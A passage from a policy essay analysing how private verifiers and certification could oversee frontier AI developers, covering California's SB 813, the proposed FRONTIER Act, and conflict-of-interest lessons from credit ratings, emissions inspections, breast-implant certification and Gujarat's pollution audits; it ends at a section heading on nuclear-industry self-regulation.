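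An AI certification can also go out of date quickly because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, whereas a UL label stays accurate as long as the factory keeps making the same switch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

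### A stock exchange as enforcer

Companies still need a reward for submitting to audits, and the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, has offered to provide one. In a press release of December 1, 2026, which Traders Magazine carried as *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, the exchange announced that it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve new listing standards. They would require an annual independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting.

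A listing standard is partly voluntary. Companies choose whether to list on this exchange, but those that do must follow its rules, which the SEC supervises. When the exchange proposed in 2019 to make its companies publish long-term policies, the commission issued a *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425*. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, resisted a call for more AI disclosure from all companies, arguing that existing rules already require them to report whatever is material. He could approve a stricter listing rule without contradicting that position, because companies would choose whether to be bound by it.

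The exchange's weakness is that companies can list elsewhere. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021) reported that the first two, Asana and Twilio, were both dual listings. Their shares would therefore have kept trading if they had lost their listings on this exchange. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, it chose Nasdaq, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The proposed standards would affect Anthropic only if it also listed on the smaller exchange or if Nasdaq copied them. By Brundage and colleagues' reasoning, a yearly examination would also be too infrequent unless something monitored the safeguards between examinations.

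### Why customers protect themselves better than strangers

In the signaling example, customers paid 40 more for a safe model because an unsafe one would have harmed them. Suppose instead that an unsafe model does 5 of harm to its customers and 35 to strangers. The total harm is the same, but customers will now pay only 5 extra for safety. No developer will spend 10 on a mark to earn 5, so the market for certification disappears even if the certifier's test is excellent.

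A hospital that buys an AI system will insist on evidence that it does not leak patient records or recommend the wrong dose. The hospital has far less reason to pay for evidence that a criminal could not use the same model against another hospital. Some safeguards even make the product worse for paying customers. A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses or software flaws protects the public but frustrates biologists and security testers doing legitimate work. When a developer gives its model's weights away, there may be no paying customer to demand a certification mark.

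Investors consider a somewhat wider range of risks. Brundage told Kahn that investors may demand audits to avoid unknown risks, and that a public company that skipped audits could face shareholder lawsuits if an accident hurt its share price. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and harm to strangers affects them only if it leads to damages, lost sales or new regulation.

Governments are the customers most likely to pay for other people's safety, because they answer to the people at risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defense. This could make an audit worthwhile for developers that want public contracts, but not for those that can do without them.

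For that reason, some groups reject voluntary certification as a main safeguard. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked Congress to require independent audits and have the government set binding safety standards. Developers could then no longer choose whether to be audited or which standard to meet, but the proposal leaves open who would conduct the audits, so private auditors could still do so.

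## Government-approved private verifiers that compete for clients

Under this design, the government states the safety outcome it wants and approves several private verifiers to audit AI developers, and each developer hires one of them. American bills usually call such a verifier an independent verification organization (IVO).

In the 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways of reaching them. Regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in better tests, which could win them clients. Unlike in Lakewood, where the city chose who would supply its policing, the company under inspection would choose its own regulator.

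*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a developer could opt in to oversight by an approved private body, which would confirm that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for injuries) over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and later sponsored a California bill based on the idea.

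### From a public goal to a private certificate

Government first sets a measurable goal, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles for self-driving cars. Firms that want to be verifiers then apply for approval, explaining what staff they have and how they would measure the outcome. A developer hires an approved verifier and gives it access to records and models. The verifier runs its tests, asks for any changes it thinks necessary, and grants or refuses a certificate. It must keep monitoring the developer afterwards. Government monitors the verifiers and withdraws approval from any whose clients do too much harm.

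The threat of withdrawing approval is real for verifiers of cars because accidents are frequent, so a verifier that passed unsafe cars would soon have a visibly worse record than its competitors. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax verifier this way. If a verifier let the yearly chance of a disaster among its clients rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without one, and during that time its record would look as good as a strict verifier's. Government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that a regulatory market was supposed to make unnecessary.

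Ball would have verifiers certify companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any legal definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. Certifying companies would also let a verifier examine their research practices, security and internal use of AI. Government could approve any number of private verifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball also expected that developers could share safety research through a verifier, whereas sharing it directly might break antitrust law.

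### What a certificate does in court

Voluntary verification needs a reward, and Ball's proposal offers a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, offered one too. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certification as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case. An amended version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

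If the hospital whose network an attacker broke into with a model's help sues the developer for negligence, it has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under the first version of the bill, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time, however strong the hospital's evidence of carelessness was.

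Under the amended version, the court would assume that the developer had been careful until the hospital brought evidence of carelessness. The formal change is small, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. But the developer could start with a favorable opinion from a state-approved expert, while the hospital would need its own expert and access to the developer's records. Some plaintiffs could not afford that and would settle for less or never sue. The presumption's effect would depend on how much evidence judges required to overcome it.

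Both California drafts offered broader protection than Ball did. His safe harbor covers misuse by customers, so a user injured by a faulty model could still sue. It also leaves companies open to claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws. The drafts covered personal injury and property damage without limiting the protection to misuse.

### When protection weakens care

Whether a safe harbor makes developers more careful depends on what the verifier checks. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The safeguard prevents $8 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. If victims would win 80 percent of suits against an uncertified developer that had left it out, such a developer would expect to pay 10% × 80% × $100 million = $8 million in damages. Installing it would cost $5 million,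 plus perhaps $2 million for legal fees and mistaken verdicts, so the developer would install it to save $1 million.

Now suppose the law gives certified developers complete immunity, and certification costs $1 million. If the verifier requires the safeguard, the developer pays $6 million in total instead of $7 million, so it signs up, takes the same care as before and no longer worries about mistaken verdicts. But if the verifier does not check for the safeguard, the developer can pay the fee, leave the safeguard out and owe its victims nothing. The chance of an accident then goes back up to 10 percent. With complete immunity, liability gives a developer no reason to take any precaution that its verifier has overlooked.

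A rebuttable presumption does less harm. If victims still win 60 percent of suits against a certified developer that left out the safeguard, the omission costs the developer $6 million in expected damages and saves it only $5 million. If they win only 30 percent, the omission costs $3 million, and the developer has a financial reason to leave the safeguard out. In this example, liability makes up for what the verifier misses only if victims win more than half of their suits.

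The reward for certification can also be too small. If victims would win only 30 percent of suits against an uncertified developer, the developer expects to lose $3 million without certification, so it will not pay $6 million for strict certification. Suits over misuse may often be this weak, because a developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Ball's bargain therefore works best where courts would otherwise be fairly tough on developers.

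The bargain also appeals less to developers as the potential damages grow, because immunity from damages they could never have paid is worth nothing to them. If lawmakers want developers to undergo verification for catastrophes of that size, they will probably have to require it.

Victims can also object to a safe harbor because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which can reveal a danger that no inspector noticed. A defense that ends the case early may keep those documents hidden, including from the officials who decide whether the verifier deserves its approval. The California drafts usefully limited the defense to models that were certified when the injury occurred. This would have given developers a reason to keep their safeguards working after release, provided that certifiers withdrew certificates promptly.

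### What California enacted

A later version of SB 813 dropped the presumption and transferred the attorney general's role to a new state commission. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 version, names Fathom as the bill's source. As of June, the bill directed the commission to write two kinds of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for verifiers to apply to developers that wanted to show they exceeded the legal requirements.

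The California Chamber of Commerce still objected, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. The chamber argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge standards in fields as different as healthcare, finance and transportation. It also feared that the commission would in effect make regulations without the usual public comment and judicial review. In a letter opposing a companion bill, AB 1405, the chamber and three technology trade groups wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognized credentials and to face legal consequences for misconduct.

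Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 now relies on the state's Government Operations Agency instead of a commission. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how verifiers can apply, what criteria they must meet and when they lose their designation. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

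SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The verifier must report its methods and funding to the state every year. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can offer the audit as evidence but gets no presumption or immunity, so the bill no longer includes the liability protection.

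The legislature also narrowed what an audit has to cover. An earlier version of the bill defined an audit as an assessment of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A verifier must still show that it can assess the risks of AI models, and it may offer clients a deeper audit. But an audit confined to the statutory definition would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care audits, which checked management practices and had no discernible effect on emissions.

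SB 813 neither requires developers to seek verification nor offers them a safe harbor for doing so, so on its own it gives them little more reason to seek it than they had before. Its main value is likely to be preparatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that it was a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in May requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers. Connecticut limits its pilot to five verifiers, few enough for the state to supervise each one closely, though developers would have less choice.

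### Compulsory verification in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered a stricter version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, a federal center would have licensed IVOs, and large frontier developers would have had to retain one. On July 23 they introduced the verification plan as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

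The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the plan. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

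The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also have one of several specified causes, such as a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A very large developer could pay for many losses of this size, so the bill covers incidents much smaller than those that would bankrupt such a company.

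Its safety goal requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so a verifier that compared only the two expected values would pass it. The people who would suffer the disaster might reasonably disagree, particularly if most of the benefits went to others. No one has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities either, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

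The verifier must report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to assess whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must file a supplementary report within a week. Commerce can order extra assessments at any time. However, the developer can release a model without the verifier's approval, so the bill does not create a licensing system.

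A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had assessed turned out not to be safe enough. But the verifier would keep its license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the weaknesses they find. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for making so much depend on this under secretary, whose office it creates in a single line of its definitions.

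The FRONTIER Act shields the verifier from some lawsuits, whereas Ball would shield the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. One practical argument for this protection is that a small auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might otherwise refuse the work. But the protection is nearly the opposite of what the California trade groups asked for, and it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless verification. The developer gets no safe harbor, so its incentives do not weaken as they do in the example above.

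| Law or bill | Who must take part | What the verifier checks | Who pays | Legal reward | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, early drafts | Nobody | Whether a model or application meets the certifier's safety requirements | State may charge certifiers fees (amended draft) | Affirmative defense; later a presumption of reasonable care | Loss of certification; certifier can lose its designation |
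| SB 813 and AB 1405, as enacted | Nobody | Internal controls needed to comply with state law; verifiers must also be able to assess risks | Client, at market rates | None, but a court may consider the audit as evidence | None on developers for declining; verifier can lose its designation |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Every developer above the threshold | Compliance with the developer's own safety plan | Developer | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
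| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Every developer above the higher threshold | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | Developer | None for the developer; near-immunity for the verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; verifier can lose its license |

Under the bill, a very large developer that refuses to hire a verifier or withholds records could owe $365 million after a year, but one that cooperates fully and then declines to follow the verifier's recommendations would face no penalty. The government can step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier that believes one is imminent must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can order the model suspended. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could lead to prison and fines of up to $10 million a day. These orders would be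 the executive branch's only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit improvised actions like those of June 2026.

Fathom supports the bill, although it had sponsored a voluntary system in California. The two positions are compatible if verification is mandatory only for the largest developers and the gravest risks. In its statement on the bill, Fathom answered the complaint that AI changes too fast for regulation by arguing that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods while the public goal stayed the same. It also recognized the enforcement gap and asked for tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This was a substantial request, because a verifier that finds a weakness has little control over a developer that can ignore its advice.

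The sponsors have since moved in that direction. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a revised outline would let the government issue corrective orders when serious risks go unaddressed. A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would lead a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. On September 16 the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until 2027, as Mark (2026) reported in *No AI regulation until next year*. Faisal found that the bill had still not reached a floor vote in late November. Unless Congress passes H.R. 9925 in the next few weeks, it will lapse when the new Congress begins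 in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

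## When the certified company pays the certifier

California's new law and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer choose its own verifier and pay it. Economists call this issuer-pays, a term from the bond market, where the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement gives AI verifiers a financial reason to be lenient with their clients, and proposes compulsory insurance instead.

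### The arithmetic of a false pass

Suppose a developer's safeguards are too weak to deserve a certificate. If its verifier refuses one, the developer moves to a rival, and the verifier loses the fees it would have earned in later years. If the verifier grants one, it keeps those fees, but someone may eventually expose the false pass, which would cost it other clients, damages or its license. A verifier that cares only about money will pass the bad client when

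future fees > chance of exposure × loss from exposure.

If passing a client secures $5 million in future fees but carries a 2 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the verifier $100 million, the expected loss is $2 million and the expected net gain is $3 million. With the other figures unchanged, the verifier would refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 5 percent or the loss above $250 million.

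A false pass usually comes to light only after something goes wrong and investigators trace it back to the inspection, so cheating is safer for the verifier when failures are rarer. If the chance of exposure falls to 0.1 percent, the expected loss from cheating is $100,000, and the verifier would need to have $5 billion at stake before cheating stopped being profitable.

Competition raises the cost of refusing a certificate and lowers the expected loss from cheating. A sole verifier loses nothing by refusing if the developer must have a certificate. If there is one rival, and the developer has a 30 percent chance of getting a pass there, refusing costs the first verifier 30% × $5 million = $1.5 million on average. That is still less than the $2 million it can expect to lose by cheating. With many rivals the chance might be 90 percent, so refusing would cost $4.5 million and the verifier would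 cheat. Competition also reduces future profits, which make up much of what a verifier loses if it is exposed. If the loss from exposure fell to $40 million, the expected loss from cheating would be $800,000, and the verifier would gain by cheating even with only one rival.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default on their bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that the agencies switched to charging the borrowers in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Making the users of AI models pay for inspections would probably run into the same problem, since one user could share a report with all the others.

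Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded to competition.

Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched investors' valuations of the bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings in industries where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

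Company accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch expanded, and Fitch's growth was unrelated to those industries' profits or demand for debt. This is evidence against the explanation that Fitch expanded where defaults were already harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had most likely reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, as in the example with a smaller loss from exposure.

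They did not study the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, whose issuers had more power over the agencies than corporate bond issuers did. Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay, because they could work from published accounts. The agencies could not rate a bundle of home loans without data from the bank that assembled it, so a bank could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hired whichever agency required the smallest cushion against losses for its top rating.

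*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two other studies that point to fees rather than ignorance. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single agency assessed collateralized debt obligations, securities made by pooling other debts. The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake.

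### Car inspections and breast implants

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state sets the price (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study), so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

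Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after Bennett and colleagues controlled for the car's age, mileage, make, model and neighborhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each rival turned a little over 1 percent of failures into passes. The effect continued up to about the sixth rival. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities, did not compete for customers, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. This makes it unlikely that garages in crowded areas were more lenient merely because they had learned tricks from their neighbors.

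Stations in their first year of business were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by becoming more lenient. They led a race to the bottom, in which certifiers win business by lowering their standards. In a new market for AI verification, every firm would be in its first year of business.

Government supervision did not prevent the problem either. New York audited every station at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licenses. That equals about 1.5 percent of the stations in the study, close to the 2 percent chance of exposure in the example. Tightening the standard may also do little if inspectors can adjust the results to fit it. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

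An inspection paid for by the manufacturer can miss a danger to health, as happened with breast implants in Europe. Under European Union law, private firms called notified bodies check medical devices, and the manufacturer hires one of them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). PIP was secretly using industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

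TÜV called the fraud "undetectable" in a statement that Medical Xpress (2018) reported. But a French appeals court ruled that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the number of implants PIP made and the amount of gel it bought from its only authorized supplier, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

The court found carelessness rather than leniency meant to keep a client's fees, so the case is weaker evidence against issuer-pays than the ratings and emissions studies. But carelessness also saves money, and the rules did little to prevent it. According to Courthouse News, the EU's highest court acknowledged that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, and had to investigate only once evidence of a fault came to light.

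### The Gujarat experiment

The ratings and emissions studies compared existing markets. Duflo and colleagues instead changed how auditors were chosen and paid, in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

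The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

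The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
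3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 percent just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted level. The colleges found that only 41 percent met the limit and 19 percent were just below it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

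The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still put 39 percent of its plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned than at those that hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from changed incentives, not from more honest firms signing up.

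The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

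The number of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported truthfully. When the regulator found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was below 10 percent. Truthful audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could usually ignore a truthful report without penalty, so better verification alone might not make them more careful.

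Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The bonus may have mattered, because reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warned that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

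Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. India followed in 2025 with national audit rules that also require random selection and bar auditors from judging companies they have advised, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest that arise from who pays the auditor, and leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue.

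### When reputation is enough

Defenders of issuer-pays reply that a certifier's main asset is its reputation, which it would destroy by passing companies that should fail. A former executive of the credit rating agency Moody's said in 1995 that preserving the agency's track record was "our bread and butter". Covitz and Harrison studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, when Fitch was still building its market share, and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

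Becker and Milbourn cite both and do not deny this. They think reputation works best when competition is modest, because a few firms sharing a profitable market have a lot to lose. Competition can also improve quality. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system.

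Issuer-pays certification can therefore work if somebody values accuracy and can recognize it. Investors lose money when a bond defaults, so they have a reason to track which agencies' ratings prove accurate. Drivers gain nothing from an accurate emissions test, and New York's garages did not reliably provide one. A frontier developer has an investor's reason to want accuracy when its own business is at risk, but its incentives are closer to a driver's when the risk is to strangers.

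### Few clients and rare failures

A rating agency has so many clients that it can lose one without much harm, but an AI verifier may have only two or three. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require only the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. If six companies qualified and three verifiers shared them equally, each client would provide about half of its verifier's income from this work. Such a client could press for a narrower review, less access or a more agreeable lead inspector without having to ask for a false pass.

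A verifier with few clients also has less to lose. In the earlier example, exposure cost $100 million. If it instead cost a small verifier only its one other client, worth $5 million in future fees, then with a 2 percent chance of exposure the verifier would be accepting an expected loss of $100,000 to keep $5 million.

Because catastrophes are rare, reputation is an even weaker check on verifiers. Becker and Milbourn note that bond defaults are infrequent and may come many years after the rating, so they give slow and imprecise feedback about a rater's accuracy. AI catastrophes would give far less feedback. Suppose a badly run developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and investigators would trace half of such disasters to a false pass. Over five years, the chance of exposure is about 0.25 percent. For that risk to outweigh $5 million in fees, the verifier would need to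 have $2 billion at stake, more than a small auditing firm is likely to be worth.

Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, can provide some of the missing feedback, but a verifier that is good at catching ordinary security lapses could still be poor at judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Remedies and their costs

Having a third party assign verifiers addresses the conflict of interest most directly, since a developer that cannot choose its verifier cannot reward a lenient one. But it also removes much of the competition for clients that was supposed to encourage verifiers to invent better tests. Government could preserve some of that incentive by giving more assignments to verifiers whose results are confirmed when others repeat their tests. A new verifier needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments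 longer than a year for complex work of this kind.

Pooled fees prevent a client from withholding payment or haggling over the price of a favorable report, but someone then has to set the fee. If it is too low, verifiers will skip work, as Gujarat's auditors did at market prices, and developers will have no way to bargain down a fee that is too high. Pooling also achieves little unless verifiers are assigned to developers, because a developer could otherwise pick the verifier it expected to be most lenient.

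Rotation limits how much a verifier can earn from any one client. If the $5 million in the example is five annual fees of $1 million, a verifier with only one year left has $1 million to gain from a false pass and $2 million to lose. The drawback is that a verifier must leave just as it has come to know the developer well. Rotation is also not enough by itself. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another plant that wanted a lenient audit. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors when Congress reformed the profession in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

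Re-testing raises the chance of exposure without waiting for an accident, which makes it especially valuable for rare catastrophes. If officials had one audit in five repeated at random, and the repeat caught half of all false passes, the chance of exposure in the example would rise to at least 10 percent. The expected loss would then be $10 million, twice the fees at stake. But re-testing requires a second team of scarce experts and gives more outsiders access to the developer's secrets. It also works better for measurements than for opinions. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

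Verifiers have more to lose from being caught in lax work if they are liable to victims. According to the law firm CMS, in *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a French ruling in the PIP implant affair recognized that a certifier could owe a duty to both patients and distributors. The certifier might not escape liability by blaming its client's fraud if a thorough inspection would have uncovered that fraud. But the threat of liability was slow and uncertain. A French court cleared the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in 2015. In 2021, 11 years after the implants left the market, an appeals court ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. Three months later, according to the company's own *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), another appeals court dismissed many plaintiffs' claims. Liability would also raise verifiers' fees and might drive small firms out of the market.

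Publishing each verifier's failure rate is cheap and could expose a verifier that passes everybody. Failure rates work best as a check when verifiers do many inspections. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to detect the effect of an extra rival in New York. If one frontier developer in five deserved to fail, an honest verifier with three clients would still pass all three about half the time. Published rates might also tempt verifiers to fail the occasional client over something trivial to look strict.

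The enacted AI laws contain few safeguards against this conflict of interest. California bans fees that depend on the result, so a developer can't openly buy a pass, but verifiers still know that an unhappy client can go elsewhere next year. The state could add stronger safeguards when it writes its criteria for verifiers. Connecticut restricts competition by allowing at most five verifiers, and evidence from ratings and emissions tests suggests that this restriction may help. But according to AI Frontiers, developers there would still typically choose and pay their verifiers.

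The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would go further. Developers would have to publish a summary of each verifier's report within 30 days, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The bill does not include assignment, pooled fees or rotation, and it shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Its most useful safeguard may be that the Commerce Department could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The department could choose assessments at random and have a different verifier repeat them, much as Gujarat did with its repeat checks, but the bill does not require random selection or a different verifier.

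## What INPO, NERC and FINRA show about industry self-regulation

A developer that dislikes its verifier can hire another. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) removes that choice, because all the companies in an industry pay a single body to write rules, inspect members and discipline violators. But the members may still act together to keep the SRO lenient. Three American SROs, in nuclear power, electricity and stockbroking, have decades of experience with this problem, and their records differ considerably.

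### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

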